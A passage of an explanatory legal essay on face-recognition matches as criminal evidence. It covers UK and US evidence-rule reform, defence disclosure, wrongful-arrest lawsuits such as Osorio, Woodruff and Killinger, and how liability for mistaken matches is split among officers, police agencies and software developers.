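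Governments of both main parties have resisted reform. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, quoting two former ministers. One said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and the other warned of unnecessary delays. The concern about delay is reasonable, since a trial could stall over proof of something as routine as the accuracy of a phone's clock. To address this, the ministry's call for evidence, which ran from January to April 2025, considered changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, and not for evidence that a device merely records.

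That is a sensible place to draw the line for detections, but it would help some people much more than others. The picture of a driver's hand is a recording, and a magistrate can look at it without relying on the software that picked it out. In the case of Daniel, the warehouse worker, the software itself generated the claim that he resembles the perfume thief, with a score of 0.87.

In February 2026 peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill*. Later that month, GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a minister, Lord Stockwood,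 had spoken of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

By 10 March the government was suggesting procedural rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer welcomed this but told the Lords that it left in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how people could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice still listed its exercise as a "closed call for evidence", and the presumption remains the law.

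The Post Office is still defending convictions that rest on older software. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting three appeals, two of them over a program called Capture. One of the three appellants, Patricia Owen, has died. The body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice is reviewing about 30 more cases. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chairman, told MPs that legislation should overturn such convictions together, but he says the organisation must follow the courts' ordinary rules until then.

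Abolishing the presumption that a computer was working properly would not be enough for Daniel. Horizon was not working properly, but face-matching software can work exactly as its developer intended and still put an innocent man at the top of its list, because it ranks people by how closely their faces match. Academics in the Probable Futures project, who want to move the burden of proof to prosecutors and developers, therefore also want prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic systems, including biometric ones, can be important evidence for the defence.

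### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show that the expert's evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. But a party might avoid these requirements by offering a computer's conclusion without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal judiciary, gives the example of a face match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

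Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to the computer's output. After public consultation, the committee drafted a tougher version that would ordinarily require the party offering the output to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

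The draft's explanatory note would help a defendant more than the rule's general wording. It tells judges to consider whether someone has validated the system in conditions close to those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to it, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result. For a face match, validation would mean testing the system on stills as poor as the one police used. A system nobody can explain would usually not satisfy the rule, unless an expert could describe its training and point to studies showing a low error rate.

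Some objectors said there was no problem yet to solve, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the original words "machine-generated evidence" would cover location data and ordinary surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics found the rule too narrow because it covers only evidence that a party admits came from AI. Some also worried that paying for technical experts would favour the richer side.

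The most awkward objection, made in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), was that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that sets out how to introduce a computer's conclusion without an expert could make doing so look approved. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is more convincing, particularly since the new draft normally requires an expert.

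In May 2025, the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the first version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts before putting its new draft out for public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

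The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. They struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Soon afterwards, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

Rule 707 would in any case not cover most face matches. The federal rules of evidence govern trials in federal courts, but state courts try most thefts and robberies. The rules also do not apply when a judge issues a warrant, which is the stage at which the match in *Tolbert* was used. Police usually describe a match as a lead, and prosecutors then build their case on the evidence it produced, so the jury may hear from a witness who picked the suspect's photograph without learning about the match.

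### Getting at the software behind a match

A defendant identified through an automated match needs disclosure to show how the match shaped the rest of the case. Francisco Arteaga faced trial for an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in 2019. A New Jersey intelligence centre had searched a still from security footage and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York City's police, whose analyst made a new still and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Witnesses later picked him out from a set of photographs.

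Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name of the software, its source code and error rates, the original and edited stills, the list of other candidates, and details of the analyst's work and training. The trial judge refused. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that the material bore on the reliability of the match, the quality of the investigation and whether someone else had committed the robbery. Because the technology was new to the courts, they thought nobody could judge how useful the material would be until the defence had seen it.

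A Florida appeals court had ruled the other way in *Lynch v. State* (2018). Officers had photographed a man selling them crack cocaine, and face-recognition software suggested Willie Lynch as a match. Lynch wanted the photographs of the other possible matches. The court held that he had not shown they would have changed the result, because he could not show that any of those people looked like the seller, but he could hardly have shown that without the photographs. Huang and Grote's separate standards for reopening a case and reversing it are meant to avoid this problem. In the court's favor, the jury could compare the officers' photograph with Lynch himself, a check that did not depend on the software.

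When developers object that their code is a trade secret, courts can let the defence's expert examine it under an order not to share it, which is a fairly well-tested approach. A New Jersey court ordered this in *State v. Pickett* (2021) for TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA. The order protects the developer against competitors, but it doesn't reduce the cost of hiring an expert who can read the code.

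Other items on Arteaga's list are also more useful than the source code. Bellovin points out that an expert would need at least the training data as well as the code, and that data may contain other people's private information. Even the developers of such systems struggle to explain their output. The candidate list and the edited stills can be understood without a programmer. If the second man on the list lived near the shop and had a record of similar robberies, a jury would easily see why that mattered. A trade secrecy claim is also weakest for these items, since they reveal what the police did in one case and very little about how the product works. A court that finds the argument over code difficult can order disclosure of the other items immediately.

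*Arteaga* binds trial courts in New Jersey but can only persuade judges elsewhere. Legislation can have a broader effect. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 requires prosecutors to disclose that police used face recognition. Defendants need to know about a search before they can ask for its records or argue about the code.

### An officer testifies to a screenshot

Suppose Daniel's case goes to trial and the prosecution calls the officer who confirmed the match. She produces a screenshot of Daniel's custody photograph beside the still, with the score of 0.87. The court now has a human witness under oath, and Daniel's lawyer can question her.

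| Question in court | Can the officer answer? | Who else might know? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the screen show, and for how long did you look? | Yes, as far as she remembers | Whoever keeps the log of her actions |
| Did you look at the other candidates? | Yes | The same |
| Had somebody brightened the still before the search? | Only if she did it or saw it done | The person who ran the search |
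| Why did Daniel score higher than the second man? | No | The developer, and perhaps not even the developer |
| How often does this version rank the wrong man first on stills this poor? | No, unless she has seen test results | An independent tester |

The first two questions can be worth asking. If the officer admits that she glanced at the screen for five seconds and never opened the second photograph, the jury will think less of her confirmation. Cross-examination is good at testing her honesty and memory, but these have no bearing on why the software produced 0.87. She can accurately describe what appeared on the screen even if that score is worthless.

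The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reached a similar view of hearsay, the rule that normally keeps out statements made outside court. The remedy for hearsay is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, but nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A certificate under the existing Rule 902(13) can establish that a computer produced a record such as the screenshot, but the other side may still object that the information in it is unreliable.

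If the officer adds that she recognises Daniel in the still, her evidence starts to sound like an ordinary identification. His lawyer should ask whether she formed that opinion before or after she saw the software's result. If it was after, her opinion is not independent of the match, and the label experiments suggest she may have accepted a weaker resemblance than she otherwise would have.

The committee's draft note suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. It also mentions that the defence can challenge a machine's conclusion without cross-examining the machine, by calling its own expert, introducing test data, or showing that the system has given inconsistent results, much as a lawyer would confront a witness with an earlier statement. If police had searched four other frames of the perfume thief and the software had ranked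 a different man first each time, those results would be strong evidence against relying on the screenshot. Daniel's lawyer could use them only if somebody had kept a record of the four searches and handed it over.

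## Who answers when the output was wrong

If Daniel, the warehouse worker whom police mistook for a perfume thief, sued over his arrest, he would have to decide whom to sue. The officer who confirmed the match doesn't know why the software matched him, and the developer has never heard of the theft. People arrested after false face matches have been suing in American courts since 2020. Whether they succeed depends more on what the defendant knew and told the judge who signed the warrant than on how bad the mistake was.

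### What each candidate knew and controlled

American federal law lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, but *qualified immunity* protects an official from paying damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, but a city is liable for its officers' violations only if the person suing shows that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the harm.

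| Candidate | Usually knows | Controls | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Both photographs, and what the investigation has found | Whether to look further, and what to tell the judge | Qualified immunity and a signed warrant |
| Supervisor | What the officer put in the request | Whether to approve it | Liable only for their own part in the violation |
| Agency | Its rules, its training and its past mistakes | Which software to use, and what evidence an arrest requires | Liable only for its own policies, customs or training |
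| Developer | Test results and the conditions in which the software fails | Default thresholds, warnings and which images the software accepts | Terms of use, and the police decisions between the match and the arrest |
| Private operator, such as a casino or bank | How often its own alerts prove wrong | What it tells the police | The police made the arrest |

### Too much blame for one person, or none for anybody

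In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's examples, investigators faulted the operators, who had believed a valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The unlit light meant only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

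Other scholars have the opposite worry, that nobody will be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn could create a *responsibility gap*, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had earlier described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. Thompson's account fits face matching better, because the people who make and use the software know that it sometimes returns lookalikes, and an identifiable person takes each step from the match to the arrest.

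Newspapers can blame the officer even when the court holds nobody liable. A person is in a moral crumple zone only if they bear more blame than their knowledge and control justify, which depends on the details of each case.

### The detective in Kentucky

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his driving licence was fake and refused. According to Diario Judicial, a legal news site, security cameras recorded his face clearly, and Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face-matching software. The software returned a custody photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed.

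Kilmer signed a criminal complaint stating that he had found the photograph using investigative tools, compared it with the video, and concluded that the men matched. A court issued a warrant on that basis. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for 15 days. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he showed he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

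Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case continue and denied Kilmer immunity for now. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, because neither side had yet presented evidence. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. If the evidence shows that he investigated more than the lawsuit claims, he could still get immunity.

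A warrant usually defeats a claim of false arrest, unless the officer obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the court about something it needed to know. On the alleged facts, Kilmer's sentence about investigative tools was the only thing connecting Osorio to the bank. His department's policy said that face recognition could not establish probable cause without further investigation, so he had notice that he needed more. Kilmer cited a precedent under which an officer who merely fails to verify information has not made a false arrest. Meredith replied that the officer in that case had relied on an FBI file, and that nobody had accused him of misleading a judge.

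Kilmer also argued that no court had held it unconstitutional to rely only on a face match. Meredith thought older rulings against unreliable evidence and reckless falsehoods were enough, and that the violation would have been obvious even without them. He imagined a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. When it says yes, the detective tells a judge that he used investigative tools. The software is far better than chance at finding the right person, and Meredith conceded that it was probably more reliable than the toy. But a judge who read only "investigative tools" could not have known which one the detective had used.

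If the allegations are right, Kilmer had a clear picture, two visibly different faces to compare and a written warning, and he chose the wording of the complaint. He would therefore not be in a moral crumple zone.

### The officer in Detroit

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for allegedly helping in a carjacking. In US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), Judge Judith Levy describes what eight officials did before the arrest:

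- Investigator Nathan Howell searched with a still from a petrol station's camera, received 73 candidates and chose Woodruff.
- A crime analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it.
- A detective put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked her.
- LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case, requested an arrest warrant.
- A police captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it.

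Nothing in the court record explained how Howell had got from 73 candidates to one, although two colleagues had checked his work.

Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, because the woman in the video had not been heavily pregnant. She testified that she told a superior, who instructed her to keep the interview short. She also testified that the decision to hold Woodruff was "above" her because the warrant was valid. She said she then tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate answered that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Police released Woodruff at seven that evening, and she went to a hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The charges remained in place until 7 March.

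On that account, Oliver was the first to know the truth but could not act on it. She still had some power, however. She kept Woodruff's phone overnight, which she explained as a way to "clear her even more", and two days after the arrest she applied for a warrant for the phone records without mentioning the pregnancy.

Woodruff's claim against Oliver failed. Levy accepted that an officer who obtains a warrant can be liable without making the arrest herself, but Woodruff had to show that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something important. Oliver had not known that Woodruff was pregnant, and there was no sign that she knew the photograph's age. She had seen a criminal record that listed a tattoo on Woodruff's right arm, but had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy thought that omitting this discrepancy might have been negligent but was not reckless,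 and that including it would not have changed the magistrate's decision.

The two cases differ in several ways. Oliver had a witness who said he had spent hours with the woman he identified, while Kilmer allegedly had only the match. Kilmer's department had a policy that put him on notice, but Detroit adopted its present rule only later. Levy also ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Finally, Woodruff's lawyer did not use what may have been her best argument, the ACLU's (2024) submission to the court that a witness identification based solely on a face match is inherently suggestive. Levy called the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling but did not rule on them because Woodruff had expressly declined to adopt the argument.

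It might not have been enough. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because no earlier case had given her fair warning. Meredith works in the same federal circuit and thought no earlier case was needed. The two views can both be right, since an officer with a witness has more reason to believe she has done enough. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*.

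Under the law as Levy applied it, officers can be liable for hiding evidence of innocence but often not for failing to look for it. Woodruff's lawyer pointed out that a fifteen-minute drive to Woodruff's house would have revealed her pregnancy. Oliver could have been liable if she had made the drive and left the pregnancy out of her application, but she never went, so she had nothing to conceal. Meredith's ruling partly corrects this problem, at least for an officer whose department has told her not to rely on a match alone.

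### Why the line-up was not a second opinion

The victim in Detroit seemed to confirm the match, but he was choosing from a line-up that the match had shaped. Police surround the suspect's photograph with *fillers*, pictures of people known to be innocent who look like the suspect. The software has already picked the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, so he will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do, since they were chosen only to resemble him. ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the complaint of a Florida man arrested after a false match, argues that such an identification "merely repeats" the match.

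Suppose a match leaves a 20 per cent chance that the suspect is guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. If police had found the suspect another way, such as through his car, a witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time when he is innocent. A pick would then raise the odds of guilt from 20:80 to (20 × 0.6):(80 × 0.1), a probability of 60 per cent. But if the software chose him because he looks like the culprit, a witness might pick him 45 per cent of the time when he is innocent. A pick would then raise the odds only to (20 × 0.6):(80 × 0.45), a probability of 25 per cent. The complaint is therefore slightly overstated, because a witness with a good memory will reject some lookalikes, but the pick adds very little.

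According to the same complaint, police had shown a witness such a line-up in more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests that followed face matches in the United States.

In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested in 2020 after a false face recognition match and a line-up. He had sued the detective, the city and its police chief. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the case showed that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that police may not arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a line-up. Police must also have independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they put a matched photograph in a line-up. The city also had to train officers in the technology's risks and audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used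 face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Under this rule, the victim's choice would not have been enough to arrest Woodruff. Oliver would have needed something like phone records placing her at the petrol station, and looking for them might have cleared her. According to the Dillon complaint, Indiana has a similar ban. But police departments have to enforce such rules. The Washington Post examined records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested at least one matched suspect without independent evidence, often against their own policies.

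Corroboration also has to connect the person to the crime, not just to the picture. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a supermarket manager in Jacksonville whom deputies arrested for trying to entice a child online. An undercover officer had received photographs of him, and face recognition correctly identified him, but the sender was an impersonator who had taken the photographs from the internet. Any number of reviewers could have rightly confirmed the match, so tracing the account that sent the messages would have been more useful.

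### The casino in Reno

Face-recognition software at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. A Reno police officer arrested him, although Killinger had a driving licence in his own name. The officer suggested that an employee of the state's motor vehicle department might have helped him get it under a false identity. The officer later accepted full responsibility for the arrest in testimony.

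The case reached a city prosecutor, who could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man. Detective Monique Sheahan then watched body-camera footage of the man receiving his ban, saw that he was someone else, and found no evidence of a conspiracy. A supervisor ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to court records described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Unlike the arresting officer, that supervisor controlled whether Sheahan wrote an internal report, from which the department might have learned what to change.

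The casino has settled with Killinger. His lawyers have asked Judge Miranda Du to find the city liable without a jury trial, arguing that it failed to train its officers. To hold the city responsible, they must first show that an officer violated Killinger's rights, and the arresting officer's testimony helps them do that. But the more the officer says that the error was his own, the easier it is for the city to deny that its training caused it.

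The error rate of the casino's alerts is also in dispute. Its security director put it at about 10 per cent. A former guard swore that it was closer to 50 per cent, that staff joked about it, and that he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 per cent. He also described constant pressure to make arrests. The difference matters for judging the casino because, if the guard was right, it could have warned police that about half of its alerts were wrong.

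It matters less for judging the officer. On the director's lower figure, the odds were 9:1 that Killinger was the banned man before anyone saw the licence. If one banned person in 1,000 carries a convincing official licence in another name, and nearly every innocent customer has one in their own, the licence changes the odds to 9:1,000, or a less than 1 per cent chance that he was the banned man. On the guard's figure, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. In either case, the officer should have given the licence far more weight than the alert.

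The training claim is serious because an officer who thinks a score of 100 per cent means certainty cannot do even this rough calculation. In a brief supporting Killinger, the ACLU and the Innocence Project point out that the scores measure resemblance, and argue that the city is liable for failing to teach officers this. Biometric Update disputes some of the brief's technical claims, but does not dispute that the scores measure resemblance.

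### Amazon's terms of use

Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail after police in and around St. Louis, Missouri, accused him of assaulting a security guard in December 2020. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that detectives searched more than 250,000 custody photographs using a blurred image of a man whose hood and medical mask hid much of his face. They had no other reason to suspect Gatlin. The guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered the attack poorly, first leaned towards another man in the line-up. An officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing, and he settled on Gatlin. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 2024.

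Gatlin sued the officers, the city and the county. In October 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the challenged claims to proceed, including one that the city had given officers the software without adequate training. As in Osorio's case, the judge took the allegations as true and did not find anyone liable.

In August 2026 Gatlin added Amazon Web Services as a defendant, alleging that detectives had used its Rekognition software and that the product was defective. The company answered that its terms prohibit police from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. It said it did not know how the St. Louis police had used the software because it does not look at customers' content without their agreement.

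That answer has some merit, because a company that sells general-purpose software cannot supervise every search, and most customers would object if it tried. But if the seller cannot see when customers break its ban, the ban protects the seller more reliably than it protects people like Gatlin. Amazon also publishes guidance advising police to weigh face comparisons alongside other compelling evidence. A police department could reasonably wonder why Amazon gives this advice about a use it forbids.

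According to Amazon's current documentation, face matching does not support images in which large parts of the face are hidden. If that was already true in 2021, the software could have rejected the picture of the masked man, or at least attached a warning to the result. Nobody has yet established which version the police used or whether it malfunctioned. Still, a developer can build an image-quality limit into the software, which it cannot do with a general instruction to be careful.

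Other suppliers rely on broader disclaimers, like the one on the Clearview AI results in the Cleveland murder case. The police chief of Middleburg Heights, a nearby suburb, told News 5 Cleveland that a match is "not evidence". The suburb has 15,000 people, and its police department made 1,377 searches in 2025, according to its data. Officers who already know that a match is only a lead learn nothing from a general disclaimer, but a warning that a particular image is too blurred, or that the second candidate scored almost as high as the first, would give them a reason to stop.

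### Defendants who point to someone else

A detective in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a nationwide warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, after police in neighbouring West Fargo passed him a face match. She spent six months in custody before the charges were dismissed. In its answer to her $10 million lawsuit, the city of Fargo emphasises that other agencies ran the searches, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city also claims immunity, denies that investigators relied on the match alone, and says any fault lies with parties outside its control or with Lipps. It admits that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training.

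In Florence, by contrast, the written policy became evidence against the detective. Without a policy, officers can more easily say that nobody warned them, but the department is easier to accuse of failing to train them. A department with a one-sentence policy may avoid both problems, since it can blame an officer for breaking a rule that never explained how to check a match. The Dillon complaint alleges roughly this about Jacksonville Beach, whose order required officers to make their own "identity determination" but didn't specify what evidence to gather. The training material for the state database gave users the same responsibility, without a minimum image quality or a procedure.

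Dillon's claim also shows that a possible defendant can drop out of a case. The original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), named the sheriff whose office runs the database, but the amended complaint does not.

Some people learn of a face recognition match too late to sue over it. A bank investigator told police in Montgomery County, Maryland, that face recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in fraud cases. Three counties charged her in 2021, and she spent six months in jail. The police did not disclose the match when they sought charges, and she did not learn of it for years. By then the three-year time limit for suing had passed, according to The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’*. An independent judicial officer reviews all charges, as one of the police departments told the newspaper, but the officer can review only what the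 police submit.

### How jurors may apportion blame

If one of these claims reaches a jury, jurors will have to judge someone who followed a machine. There is little direct evidence of how they would do this in a policing case, but experiments on cars and medicine give some indication.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both erred, they reduced the machine's share of the blame. This is close to what Elish predicted. Human and machine also both err when an officer carelessly confirms a false match.

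Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged doctors who followed advice to give standard treatment more favorably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment, and gave standard treatment instead, got no similar protection.

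In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI software had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 73 per cent when the software had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 per cent. In the bleed case, the effect largely disappeared when participants learned that half of the software's positive findings were false alarms.

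A reviewer who cancels a gun alert is in a similar position to that radiologist. If the gun is real, jurors will probably judge her more harshly than if there had been no alert, which gives her another reason to confirm doubtful alerts. Publishing the system's false-alert rate might protect her. Peppermill's guards, for example, could more easily have defended ignoring an alert if the casino had recorded that half were wrong. But none of these experiments concerned an innocent person harmed by an arrest. Jurors might be less forgiving of an officer who trusted the computer if they met a woman arrested while heavily pregnant.

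### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make some claims against developers easier. It expressly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Under the directive, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The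 company can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive also limits some of the defences in the American cases. A company cannot use contract terms to exclude its liability to the injured person, or pay less because someone else, such as a careless officer, contributed to the damage. A court still considers the company's instructions when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect, but it can also consider whether police would foreseeably ignore a prohibition.

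Daniel might gain little from the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a night in a cell, so he would need something like a diagnosis of trauma. He would also have to argue that the software was defective, although it may have worked as intended. Brandon Upchurch would have a stronger claim under such a law. A police dog seized and injured him in Toledo after a camera reportedly misread a number plate, and misreading a digit looks more like a defect than confusing two people who look alike.

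The directive also gives neither of them a claim against the police, who did not make the software. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to help people prove that someone's fault had caused harm through AI, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

### Where the burden should fall

The case for holding the officer liable is that she is often the person who can most easily catch the mistake. Kilmer could have telephoned Osorio's employer, and the officer in Reno was holding a valid licence. Personal liability also seems fair when an officer misleads a judge. But it is a weak way to prevent ordinary mistakes. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers in 44 large American police forces had paid 0.02 per cent of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. A lawsuit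 may worry an officer for months, but the payment may not change her behaviour, and she cannot rewrite the training or replace the software.

Developers have the test results and can change the product for every customer at once. The argument for making them pay is strongest when they could have predicted the failure, as with a search on a masked face. But the developer does not know whether a detective has checked an alibi, and in the Jacksonville case its software found the right face. If it had to pay for every wrongful arrest after a match, it would also be covering the cost of police carelessness, which would most benefit the forces that investigated least.

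The police agency seems best placed to bear the main responsibility. It chooses the software, decides what evidence an arrest requires, and can discipline an officer who ignores the rules. It can also bargain with the developer for error rates, logs and a contribution to damages, which a wrongly arrested person cannot do. Under current American law, however, Woodruff could not recover damages from Detroit merely because one of its officers had been careless.

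Suppose that a police force makes 100 arrests a year after face matches, that three are of the wrong person, and that each wrongful arrest costs the force $300,000, the amount Detroit paid Williams. An extra day of investigation in every case costs $60,000 in total and prevents half of the mistakes. This saves the force $450,000 in compensation, far more than the extra day costs. But if only one wrongly arrested person in ten discovers the match, sues in time and wins, the expected saving falls to $45,000, and the force would save money by skipping the extra day.

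An agency's liability therefore gives it a reason to investigate only if the people it arrests can find out why they were arrested. Police should have to tell a suspect about the match when they arrest him, and the time limit for suing should start only when he learns of it, two protections that Kimberlee Williams did not have.
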